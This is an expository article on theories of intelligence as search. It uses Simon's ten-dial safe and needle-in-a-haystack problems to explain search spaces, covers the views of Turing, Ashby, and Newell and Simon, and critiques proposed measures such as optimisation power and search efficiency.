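# Intelligence as search: models of the mind as a searcher of possibilities, and the codebreaking analogy

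## What a search space is, and why its size is not its difficulty

Many accounts of intelligence describe it as a kind of search. A mathematician looking for a proof, a bird looking for food and a program choosing a chess move all have more options than they could examine one by one, and on these accounts intelligence is whatever lets them find a good option anyway. The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing. Writers on artificial intelligence still use it, and they often illustrate it with codebreaking, where the codebreaker has to find the one key among all the possible keys that decrypts the message.

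The *search space* is the set of all options a searcher looks through for an answer, and the *target* is the part of that set that counts as good enough. *Brute-force search* means trying options one after another with no guidance about which to try next. A problem with an enormous search space is often not very hard, and a safe with ten dials shows why.

### The parts of a search model

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976), in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, reduced a problem to a test, which recognises a solution, and a generator, which produces candidates. People have a problem when they know what would count as success but have no generator that immediately produces it. In chess, one of their examples, checkmate is easy to recognise and legal moves are easy to produce, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players and programs have to generate alternatives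 and evaluate them.

The *State Spaces* section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook gives a longer list: a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function from each action to the state it leads to, a test for the goal, and a criterion of quality, which may include a cost for each action. Most of this amounts to a set of options, moves between them, a test for success and a cost per try. The moves matter more in some problems than in others. You can turn a dial to any number, but the textbook's delivery robot has to get past doors that open in only one direction.

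In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, the behavioural biologists Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues (2012) add a condition that the computer scientists' lists leave out, that the searcher must be uncertain where the goal is. Leafing through a book for a passage is search, but looking it up in the index isn't, even though the book has the same number of pages. So whether a task calls for search depends partly on what the searcher already has available.

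### How options multiply

Search spaces get large because independent choices multiply. If there are n choices with k possible values each, there are kⁿ combinations. Poole and Mackworth describe a video game in which an agent moves around a grid, burns fuel and collects four coins. A state has to record the agent's position, the fuel left and which coins the agent has. With 100 open squares and fuel levels from 0 to 20, that makes 100 × 21 × 2⁴, or 33,600 states, and a fifth coin would double the number. Leaving something out shrinks the space just as quickly, so its size depends partly on how someone chose to describe the problem. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot, for example, has states that omit the colour of the floor, on the assumption that it doesn't affect the deliveries.

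Sequences of moves multiply in the same way. If every position allows B moves, then there are B to the power D possible sequences of D moves. With 30 moves available at each position, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves.

Numbers like these are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. One *bit* is one halving of the remaining options, so 10 bits is a factor of 1,024 and 20 bits is a factor of about a million. A space of N options measures log₂ N bits. Multiplication becomes addition, so each yes-or-no choice adds one bit and each dial with 100 settings adds about 6.6. Cryptographers give the length of a cipher's secret key in bits for the same reason. One more bit looks like a small change, but it doubles the work of brute force. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes this relation in H. Jacobson's model of evolution. The expected time for a random process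 to hit a particular state is inversely proportional to that state's probability, so it grows exponentially with the state's information, which is the logarithm of its improbability.

### Simon's safe

The safe comes from the same paper; Simon credits the example to D. P. Simon. Its lock has ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, so there are 100¹⁰ or 10²⁰ possible combinations, about 66.4 bits. Someone who tries combinations blindly can expect to test about half of them, or 5 × 10¹⁹ (Simon's "fifty billion billion"), before finding the right one. At one try per second, this takes about 1.6 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

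Now suppose that a defect makes each dial click audibly at its correct setting. The burglar turns the first dial until it clicks, which takes 50 tries on average, leaves it there and goes on to the next. All ten dials take an average of 500 tries, or a little over eight minutes. The lock still has 10²⁰ combinations, only one of which opens it, but the feedback from the clicks has cut the work by a factor of 10¹⁷.

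The clicks reduce the burglar's search from ten 100s multiplied together to ten 100s added together, or 1,000. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this kind of gain "selection by components". The gain is smaller if a click sounds only when a whole group of dials is right at once, and the burglar works on one group at a time.

| Dials that must be right together | Average number of tries | Time at one try per second |
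|---|---|---|
| 10 (no clicks) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 trillion years |
| 5 | 10 billion | about 320 years |
| 2 | 25,000 | about 7 hours |
| 1 | 500 | about 8 minutes |

The burglar could need far fewer than five hundred tries if each dial showed whether the right number was higher or lower than the current one. Halving the range each time would take at most 7 readings per dial, or 70 in all. That is close to the minimum, because the combination holds 66.4 bits of information, and no scheme of yes-or-no questions can guarantee finding it in fewer than 67 answers. By comparison, a failed try on the silent safe rules out only one combination in 10²⁰.

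Prior knowledge can help a burglar too, as clicks do. Simon traces the selectivity of problem solvers to two sources: feedback from the paths they have already tried, and previous experience. A burglar who knows that the owner always sets every dial to the same number has only 100 combinations to try, even if the dials never click. The general word for both kinds of help is *structure*: any regularity in a search space that lets a searcher use one trial, or prior knowledge, to infer something about untried options. A rule that exploits structure, such as "try repeated numbers first", is a *heuristic*. It picks which options to try first and usually saves work, but if the burglar has misjudged the owner, it wastes 100 tries.

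Simon warned that the safe example may overstate the savings possible in biological evolution, because it assumes that all arrangements are equally probable. His other example in the paper is a pair of watchmakers. One assembles each watch from about 1,000 parts in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. On Simon's figures, the second man works about 4,000 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the factor of 10¹⁷ for the safe.

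### The needle in a haystack

The safe without clicks is an instance of a *needle-in-a-haystack problem*, a search in which a failed try reveals only that this option is wrong. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) formalize this in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*. One point in the space scores 1, every other point scores 0, and the searcher can learn the scores only by querying one point at a time. They prove that the best possible method needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average in a space of N points. If the right point is equally likely to be anywhere, then after any number of failures the remaining points are still equally likely, so no rule for choosing the next one can beat any other. Memory helps only a little, since a searcher who picks points at random and forgets them needs N queries on average, about twice as many as the best method.

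Newell and Simon concluded that if solutions are scattered at random, so that no information could help any generator do better than chance, then no system can show more intelligence than another in finding them, though one may have better luck.

Whether a problem is a needle problem depends on what the searcher can observe as well as on the space. Droste and his colleagues point out that the needle is trivial to find for anyone who can read the description of the problem, since the description has to specify where the needle is. Their better example is the standard task of finding the cheapest routes from one starting point to every other point in a network. Suppose the searcher proposes a complete set of routes and gets back only the total cost, and every link outside the correct set is infinitely expensive. Then every wrong proposal scores infinity, and the task is a needle in a haystack.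 If the searcher instead gets back a separate cost for each destination, these costs give partial feedback, as the clicks of the safe do, and the number of queries grows only linearly.

### Four quantities behind "a huge space"

Someone who calls a search space huge may mean that it contains many options, that few of them are any good, that a searcher learns little from failed tries, or that each try takes a lot of time or effort. These properties vary independently.

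If the safe had an eleventh dial with no connection to the bolt, the space would be a hundred times larger, but a hundred combinations would open the lock instead of one. A burglar who tried combinations at random, without keeping track, would need 10²⁰ tries on average with or without the extra dial. The difficulty of blind search depends on the size of the space divided by the size of the target. The target often depends on how good a solution the searcher requires. Poole and Mackworth note that an agent may accept any solution within, say, 10% of the best, and lowering the standard like this can enlarge the target without changing the space.

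Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, calculate how much a larger target shortens a search without feedback. The space is all strings of n zeros and ones, and the target is every string with at most k zeros. The searcher flips one randomly chosen digit at a time and keeps the result unless it scores worse. All failing strings score the same, so the searcher wanders at random until it hits the target. When k is small compared with n, the expected number of steps is close to 2ⁿ divided by the number of ways to choose k digits out of n. For strings of 100 digits, that means about 10³⁰ steps with a single correct string, roughly 10²² when the target allows five zeros, and roughly 10¹⁷ when it allows ten. A blind walk is still hopeless in the last case, even though the target contains nearly twenty trillion strings.

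Even limited feedback can make a large space much easier to search. In Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), the target is a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) wiring patterns gives an organism any advantage. Genes can fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it for the organism to set by random trial during its life. An organism with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has one chance in 1,024 of hitting the right pattern on each trial, so learning tends to make a partly correct set of genes advantageous. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack "when someone tells you when you are getting ...". Their simulated populations found the right pattern after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, but never found it without learning.

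More feedback can also make a search slower. Droste and colleagues discuss a "trap" problem in which a string's score is the number of ones it contains, except that one hidden string scores higher than all the rest. If the hidden string contains few ones, a searcher that follows the rising scores ends up at the string of all ones, and typical heuristics take much longer to find the hidden string than random guessing would.

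The total effort of a search is the number of tries multiplied by the effort each one takes. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, and it takes much less time and energy. For a foraging animal, much of the effort goes into moving. Hutchinson and colleagues report that experiments have generally confirmed the prediction that animals stay longer in each patch of food when the next patch is further away. However, reducing the effort per try does not stop a blind search from growing exponentially. A machine that tests a billion combinations per second would still need about 1,600 years to open the silent safe, and five more dials would more than cancel its advantage over the burglar.

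The number of tries can also understate how much computation a search needs. Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. A searcher can ask about every pair of points, reconstruct the network, work out the answer and submit it as the last query. This takes only n(n − 1)/2 + 1 queries for n points, but the computation before the last query may take exponentially long.

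Writers who use the vocabulary of search disagree about how much it explains. Turing, Ashby, and Newell and Simon saw intelligent action itself as search, with heuristics to keep it manageable. Others have tried to measure intelligence by how much search it saves. Critics of both views hold that framing a problem well and knowing things about it matter more than searching. A separate objection is that some problems are hard for any searcher, however intelligent. Writers also disagree about whether a larger space makes intelligence more valuable, whether a codebreaker's search for a secret key resembles a search for a needle in a haystack, and how much of what today's AI systems achieve comes from search.

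## The view that intelligent action is search: Turing, Ashby, Newell and Simon

Turing (1948, 1950), Ashby (1956), and Newell and Simon (1975) made the classic case for the view that intelligent action is search. They all thought that solving a problem means picking an acceptable option out of a very large set. They differed over whether this is a convenient way to describe problems, a fact about how minds work, or a standard for comparing one mind with another.

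### Turing's three kinds of search

Turing had spent the war breaking German ciphers. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he asked how a machine could show initiative. He observed that many problems requiring initiative consist of finding a number with some stated property. This covers more than arithmetic, because one can number all possible computer programs and then look for the number of one that does a given job. Turing proposed assuming that every problem can be reduced to this form until someone produced one that clearly couldn't.

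The crudest way to solve such a problem is to test the numbers in order, which Turing expected to work only in the simplest cases. A better machine would contain a system of logic and look for a proof that yields the answer. He called this *intellectual search*, a search by a brain for combinations with particular properties. In *evolutionary search*, one of two other kinds he named, the combinations are sets of genes, and the test is whether they help their carriers survive. Turing thought the success of evolution confirmed, to some extent, the idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search.

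*Cultural search* is the human community's search for new techniques. Turing held that a person who grows up in isolation develops no intellectual power. In his account, people spend about their first twenty years absorbing techniques that others have found, and then perhaps make a few discoveries, which they pass on. If he was right, much of what looks like one person's cleverness comes from other people's searching. A student who solves a problem with calculus searches very little, because the student is using methods that Newton, Leibniz and their successors already found.

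Turing returned to search in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he described a machine's learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy its teacher. He asked whether this search should be systematic or random, and compared the two methods on the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. You can count upwards from 51, or pick numbers at random until one works. Picking at random requires no record of the numbers tried, though it may repeat some. Counting avoids repeats, but you may have to get through an enormous block without any solutions first. Turing preferred the random method for learning because a teacher would probably accept many forms of behaviour. He added that evolution cannot search systematically, because nothing keeps a record of the gene combinations already tried.

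Random search does badly on the digit puzzle. Only 81 works, so counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random picking takes about 150 tries on average. Turing's advice makes more sense when there are many solutions. If 1,000 options in a million are good, random picking takes 1,000 tries on average wherever the good ones lie, but searching in order may take hundreds of thousands of tries to reach the first. Both methods ignore structure, such as the fact that the answer to the digit puzzle has to be a perfect square, which leaves seven candidates.

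Turing wanted the machine to accept instructions in a language so that it wouldn't have to learn by blind trial alone. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed their number. His example was a child who had to learn the poem *Casabianca* by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. Some of the instructions would tell the machine which rule of logic to apply next. Logic permits a very large number of steps at each stage of an argument, and Turing wrote that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The footling reasoner also reasons correctly but spends its time on valid steps that lead nowhere.

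### Ashby's argument that selection can be amplified

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems too hard for any human. He set aside the question of what intelligence "really" is and asked where the answers to people's problems can be found. He concluded that any sufficiently long random sequence contains them all. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

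A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, the wrong versions stop appearing, so the child becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby took the same view of genius. New ideas are easy to generate, and he thought people should admire a genius's judgment in rejecting most of them. On this account, getting an answer means making an *appropriate selection* from the possibilities.

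Ashby argued that a machine can select better than its designer, against the objection that it can select only what the designer made it select. He compared selection to mechanical power. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory, though a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys could have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. The stoker uses a small amount of energy to lift the coal, and the burning coal then releases much more. Energy is conserved at both stages. Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

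Ashby measured the gain in bits. If you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to call Green, you have made a one-bit selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

The stoker's extra energy comes from the coal, and the secretary's extra selectivity comes from the directory, which somebody else had to compile. A machine meant to outdo everyone needs a source of selectivity that doesn't depend on anyone having already found the answer. Ashby proposed a machine in which one part makes random changes to a system and another part stops the changes only when the system meets a stated condition. In his example, the system is a national economy, and the conditions are fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The designer only has to state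 the conditions, and the machine has to find an organisation of society that meets them.

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that disturbed one another, each with a needle, and the condition was that all four needles rest at the centre. However a bystander changed the settings, the machine tried new ones from a random list of about 300,000 combinations until the needles settled there again. Ashby had supplied the list without working out which combinations would succeed. So the Homeostat refutes the objection, at least on a small scale, because it made selections of up to about 18 bits that Ashby had not made for it.

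It is much less clear that the method would work for an economy, where a single trial could take years and a bad one could do great harm. Ashby's first remedy was to search in a model instead. He noted that Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. He devoted the rest of the paper to the number of trials. If a solution has to specify 1,000 quantities with 100 possible values each, a machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would need roughly 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. If the quantities can be set one at a time, like the dials of Simon's clicking safe, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take just over a day at one per second.

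Real problems lie somewhere between these two cases. Ashby expected most to be far from the worst case, because nature is full of continuous relations, in which a small change has a small effect, and because past experience usually rules out many options. He also thought that social and economic systems often divide into partly independent pieces, though he conceded that nobody had explored this adequately. He concluded only that the possibility of the method working was "still open".

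His account also starts from a set of options that somebody has already drawn up. *Intelligence*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, divides intelligence into the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and the ability to choose well among the things distinguished, and associates Ashby largely with the second. In the economic example, before the machine can select anything, somebody has to decide which features of society it may vary.

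### The heuristic search hypothesis on one equation

Researchers had been writing problem-solving programs for twenty years when Newell and Simon gave their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The lecture was about physical symbol systems, their term for anything that stores patterns that can stand for things and has processes for creating and changing them. Their main examples were people and computers. Their *heuristic search hypothesis* is that such a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". It has to work this way because it can carry out only a limited number of steps. A system with unlimited resources could follow every possibility at once and would not need to choose.

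They illustrated the hypothesis with a simple algebraic equation. With numbers in place of their letters, it might be

7X + 4 = 3X + 90.

The simplest method, *generate-and-test*, is to try one number after another in the equation until the two sides are equal. A generator that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on will never reach the solution, which is 21.5. Newell and Simon would not call this generator intelligent.

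A better method searches through equations. Newell and Simon's term *problem space* covers much the same things as Poole and Mackworth's list: situations, moves between them and a goal. Here the situations are equations, the starting point is the equation above, and the goal is any equation of the form "X = a number". Each move does the same thing to both sides: adding, subtracting, or multiplying or dividing by something other than zero. These moves don't change the solution, but a solver can still make moves that bring it no closer. Ten permitted moves at each point would give 1,000 sequences of three moves, most of them useless.

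In *means-ends analysis*, the solver compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference between them, and chooses a move that removes it.

| Current equation | Difference from "X = a number" | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 7X + 4 = 3X + 90 | There is an X on the right | Subtract 3X from both sides |
| 4X + 4 = 90 | There is an extra 4 on the left | Subtract 4 from both sides |
| 4X = 86 | X is multiplied by 4 | Divide both sides by 4 |
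| X = 21.5 | None | Stop |

Two kinds of information guided these moves. The rule of doing the same thing to both sides holds for every equation of this type, so it can be built permanently into the generator. The differences change at every step, so the solver has to look for them each time. Newell and Simon stressed that all of this guidance was available in the problem, so its source was not mysterious.

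In this example the solver never has to back up. The lecture describes it as a search with trials but no errors, in which every situation leads to exactly one next situation. Most problems allow several plausible moves at each point, and heuristics then slow the growth in possibilities but seldom prevent it. One of these heuristics is means-ends analysis, which was central to Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program of about 1957. Another is *best-first search*, which always continues from whichever situation reached so far looks closest to the goal.

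### Likely solutions first

Newell and Simon held that a system is intelligent to the extent that real solutions tend to appear early among the candidates it generates. For a system with limited resources, they wrote, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". This requires that the problem contain some pattern, that the system be able to detect it, and that the system generate candidates differently depending on what it has detected.

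A more intelligent system may therefore do less searching. Chess programs of the time could examine a million branches or more before a move, while evidence suggested that grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. The grandmasters looked about as far ahead as the programs did, but considered very few moves at each point. Newell and Simon therefore denied that the amount of search measures the amount of intelligence. In their view, a task is a problem because it *would* take a lot of search without intelligence. A system with enough knowledge goes straight to its goal, and faces a long search only where it lacks knowledge.

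Newell and Simon expected further progress to come from systems that made better use of what they knew. One way was to carry a discovery from one part of a search to another. Hans Berliner, who worked on chess programs, was trying to trace a weakness in a position back to the move that caused it. The program could then expect the same weakness in every line of play that followed from that move, instead of rediscovering it many times. Newell and Simon also hoped for gains from recognising familiar patterns and choosing a better problem space, both of which critics of the search view emphasise.

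They were less accurate about what raw speed could do. They said that good chess by brute force was possible in theory, but that experience with large search trees had made it look much less promising than before. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also relied on a good deal of chess knowledge, so it wasn't purely brute force, but it showed that a machine could match the best human players while searching vastly more positions than they do.

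### Three claims in one thesis

"Intelligence is search" can mean that every problem can be described as a search, that minds work by searching, or that being smarter means searching better.

The claim that every problem can be described as a search is a weak one, because the description requires only a set of candidates and a test. Even a child who knows 12 × 12 by heart, and considers no other number, can be described as searching the whole numbers for the one that equals 12 × 12. No observation could refute the claim, but the description can still be useful because it raises the questions of how many candidates there are and what structure they have. Turing's working assumption of 1948 was a claim of this kind, though he left room for a counterexample. Ashby described problem-solving as a hunt for acceptable points among many unacceptable ones, and called this a "perfectly general representation".

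The claim that minds work by searching is empirical, and Newell and Simon said that it rested on evidence and had not been derived from other premises. In *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as it stood in 1970, they introduced the subject by asking what a scientific theory of a magician's tricks would have to do. It should predict how the magician performs on specified tasks and explain which processes produce the result. For the equation above, such a theory should predict some of the lines a person writes before reaching 21.5. Newell and Simon drew many of the mechanisms of the General Problem Solver from records of people who thought aloud while solving problems, so they had evidence about the steps as well as the answers.

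Evidence about the steps matters because correct answers alone don't show how a system reached them. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's 1950 paper recounts an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956. They argued that a machine could in principle store a reply to every possible conversation in an enormous table and look up the right one. It would converse like a person without working anything out. Copeland answers that no real machine could store such a table or search it in a reasonable time. This fits Newell and Simon's reasoning that limited resources make heuristic search necessary.

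One weakness in their case is that they counted the algebra procedure as search although it never considers an alternative. If a single chain of steps counts, so does nearly any step-by-step calculation, and the empirical claim is reduced to the trivial one that intelligent action can be described as search. The claim is easier to test if "search" means that the system produces several candidates and rejects some of them. By that definition, the grandmasters still search a little, but someone who solves the equation by routine doesn't search at all.

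The other weakness is the choice of tasks. Researchers had started with puzzles, games and other well-structured problems, which suit the hypothesis best. Newell and Simon acknowledged that programs were still far below human level at seeing, understanding speech and moving around in the physical world. They attributed part of the human advantage to the extensive parallel processing in the eye and ear. So by 1975 the claim had good support for deliberate problem-solving but much less for perception.

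Turing also made a claim about minds when he wrote that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, but his evidence was weaker. The success of evolution shows that variation and selection can produce very good designs, but not that brains work in a similar way. The issue doesn't arise in Ashby's paper on the amplifier, because he judged systems by whether they arrive at the right answer.

Ashby, Newell and Simon all held that being more intelligent means searching better, but Ashby judged a system by how large a range of possibilities it could select from, while Newell and Simon judged it by how few tries it wasted. The Homeostat does well by Ashby's standard because it can pick a working combination out of 300,000. It shows hardly any intelligence by Newell and Simon's standard because it doesn't use failed combinations to help choose the next one.

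Turing offered no scale, although his brilliant reasoner is close to Newell and Simon's idea. He did care about speed. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted by Copeland, the mathematician Max Newman said that a computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that this "time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty. A faster machine with the same blind method does better by Ashby's standard, because it can make larger selections in the time available, but not by Newell and Simon's, because it wastes just as many tries.

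## Measuring intelligence by how much search it saves

Later writers turned the standards of Ashby and of Newell and Simon into formulas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, measures how small a target an agent hits, much as Ashby measured selection. The cognitive scientist Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin measure how much less effort an agent spends than a blind searcher would, which is closer to Newell and Simon's concern with wasted tries. Both formulas use random search as their baseline, and much of the difficulty with them is deciding what "random" means.

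### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, introduced his measure with a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would give a vehicle as good as a Corolla. To put a number on this, you rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The *optimisation power* is the negative logarithm of that share:

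optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this with older definitions from AI researchers. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, for example, had defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like "an immense search space". Yudkowsky added a measure, in bits, of how rare such solutions are.

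The formula requires a ranking of outcomes, and observers usually have to guess it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips with a random-looking result. If you could make up preferences afterwards, you could claim that a mind wanted exactly this sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. To prevent this, he requires that assuming a mind with certain preferences shorten your total description of what happens, including the cost of stating the preferences. Stating that a mind wants this particular sequence takes 30 bits, as many as stating the sequence itself, so the assumption doesn't shorten the description.

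Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To account for efficiency, he proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Optimisation power alone doesn't reflect how long a search takes, so the burglar who opens Simon's safe scores 66.4 bits whether the job takes eight minutes or a trillion years. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search usually comes out best if you ignore the time and the number of trials. Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers get their results with vastly less time and material, even though people can't yet build a butterfly. He also required success in many domains, which excludes a program that only plays chess. He regarded the definition as an ideal to approximate, since nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems.

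### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare costs instead of outcomes. They start from Newell and Simon's problem space and add the moves that are physically impossible, the way the system evaluates its situation, and how many steps ahead it can look. Every move has a cost, which may be in time, energy or steps. *Search efficiency*, or K, is

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of a random walk to the goal ÷ the agent's expected cost)

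If a random walk takes a million steps and the agent takes a hundred, K is 4. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each further unit means ten times fewer steps, or about 3.3 bits. The random walker must face the same problem as the agent, with the same permitted moves and costs.

Simon's safe shows how the two measures differ. A random walker who resets all ten dials on every try needs 10²⁰ tries on average.

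| How the burglar works | Average tries | Optimisation power | Bits per try | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts through all combinations | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 66.4 bits | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.3 |
| Listens for clicks | 500 | 66.4 bits | 0.13 | 17.3 |
| Knows that the owner repeats one number | 50 | 66.4 bits | 1.3 | 18.3 |

K separates the burglar who merely avoids repeats from the two who exploit structure, and optimisation power doesn't.

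Chis-Ciure and Levin also want to add up K across the stages of a search, so that biologists can work out how much cells and tissues each contribute. This works only if the savings at each stage multiply, as they do when a blind searcher would have to get every stage right at once. It fails for two tasks done one after the other. If each takes a random walker 10,000 steps and the agent 100, the totals are 20,000 and 200, so K for the pair is 2, the same as for each task alone, whereas adding would give 4.

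### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated K for two organisms. One is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which has to crawl ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, to a patch of food and finds the way by sensing a gradient of a chemical called cyclic AMP. To estimate how long a random walk would take, they divided the square of the distance by the rate at which real cells spread out when they wander, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the time for a cell that follows the gradient at 100 seconds, so the cell is 150 to 200 times as fast as the random walk, and K is 2.18 to 2.30.

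They note that another common formula for the random walk would halve its time and lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The figure of 100 seconds seems less reliable, because the same paper describes the cell as pushing out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If the cell advances by one protrusion at a time, it needs about 500 seconds, and K is only about 1.5 or 1.6. The amoeba would still be 30 or 40 times faster than a random walk.

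The gradient helps the amoeba the way the clicks help the burglar. In a dish without a gradient, the same cell would wander at random and have a K of 0. So K measures how well a cell does in a particular environment, and a high score may be partly due to the guidance that environment offers.

The other organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In experiments that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019, a solution of barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance isn't a permanent genetic change, because worms that spend 30 days in fresh water lose it. In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences had changed in activity.

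Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a coordinated change in ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. A headless fragment contains about 100,000 stem cells, and they assume each cell can test one new set of genes per 30-hour division cycle. Testing every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

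Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, since the model leaves out most of the worm's genes and everything that happens to a protein after the cell has made it. But they assumed the number ten, and K depends heavily on it. The same calculation with other numbers gives:

| Genes that must change together | Time to test every set | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
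| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10⁴² years | 43.7 |

The model also assumes that only one set of genes works and that the blind searcher gets no partial feedback. If a million sets worked, K would fall from 21 to about 15. If changing any one of the ten genes made a cell slightly healthier, 2,700 single-gene tests would identify all ten, and 100,000 cells could run those tests in one division cycle. A K of 21 could therefore come from a very simple search with plenty of feedback. The gene measurements can't show whether the cells searched this way, because they come from fully regrown heads.

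Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipated the objection that organisms obviously do better than blind search. They replied that quantifying the advantage turns this truism into a claim that people can test and refute. That is a fair answer for the amoeba, where both times come from observation, but most of the worm's 21 comes from the assumption about ten genes.

### Efficiency Theory

In *Efficiency Theory* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already proposed brute force as a common standard for measuring information, computation and intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force. An efficient algorithm can show intelligence in a narrow domain, but general intelligence requires designing such algorithms for a variety of problems.

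Yampolskiy treats knowledge the same way, calling information knowledge only when the receiver can get at it efficiently. If I tell you the product of two large prime numbers instead of the primes themselves, you have enough information to determine both, but recovering them may take an enormous amount of computation.

He also suggests ranking algorithms by the least intelligence that someone needs to devise or understand them. Brute force would rank near the bottom, and the AKS test, an ingenious method for deciding whether a number is prime, would rank much higher. He concedes that nobody can currently compute this measure, and proposes rough substitutes such as the number of papers on a problem. But a fashionable easy problem may attract more papers than a neglected hard one. The reasoning is also circular, because he defines intelligence by the algorithms it can produce and then ranks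 the algorithms by the intelligence they require. So Efficiency Theory defines intelligence without providing a usable scale for measuring it, though its distinction between running an efficient algorithm and designing one is useful.

### Padding and the choice of baseline

Suppose that someone adds 1,023 worthless options to a problem for every existing one. The agent ignores them and does exactly what it did before. But the share of outcomes at least as good as its own is now 1,024 times smaller, so its optimisation power has gone up by 10 bits. K goes up too, by about 3, because the random walker now needs about 1,024 times as many steps. (Unlike the eleventh dial on Simon's safe, padding adds no good options.)

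Padding raises two agents' scores on the same problem by the same amount, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. But it can reverse their ranking if you divide each score by the resources used. Suppose agent A achieves 30 bits with two units of energy and agent B achieves 12 bits with one. A leads by 15 bits per unit to 12. If padding adds 10 bits to each score, B leads by 22 bits per unit to 20.

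The economist Robin Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output varies with each input. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was crude. If one mind got 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another got 80 bits from two trillion, they would score the same per calculation, though the second might be much better designed. A blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to get the extra 40 bits.

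*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) deals with padding by weighting each option by its probability under a *default distribution*, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Optimisation power is −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. Two bits means that there was one chance in four of doing this well by default. Adding worthless options that would never come about by default makes no difference, because their probability is zero.

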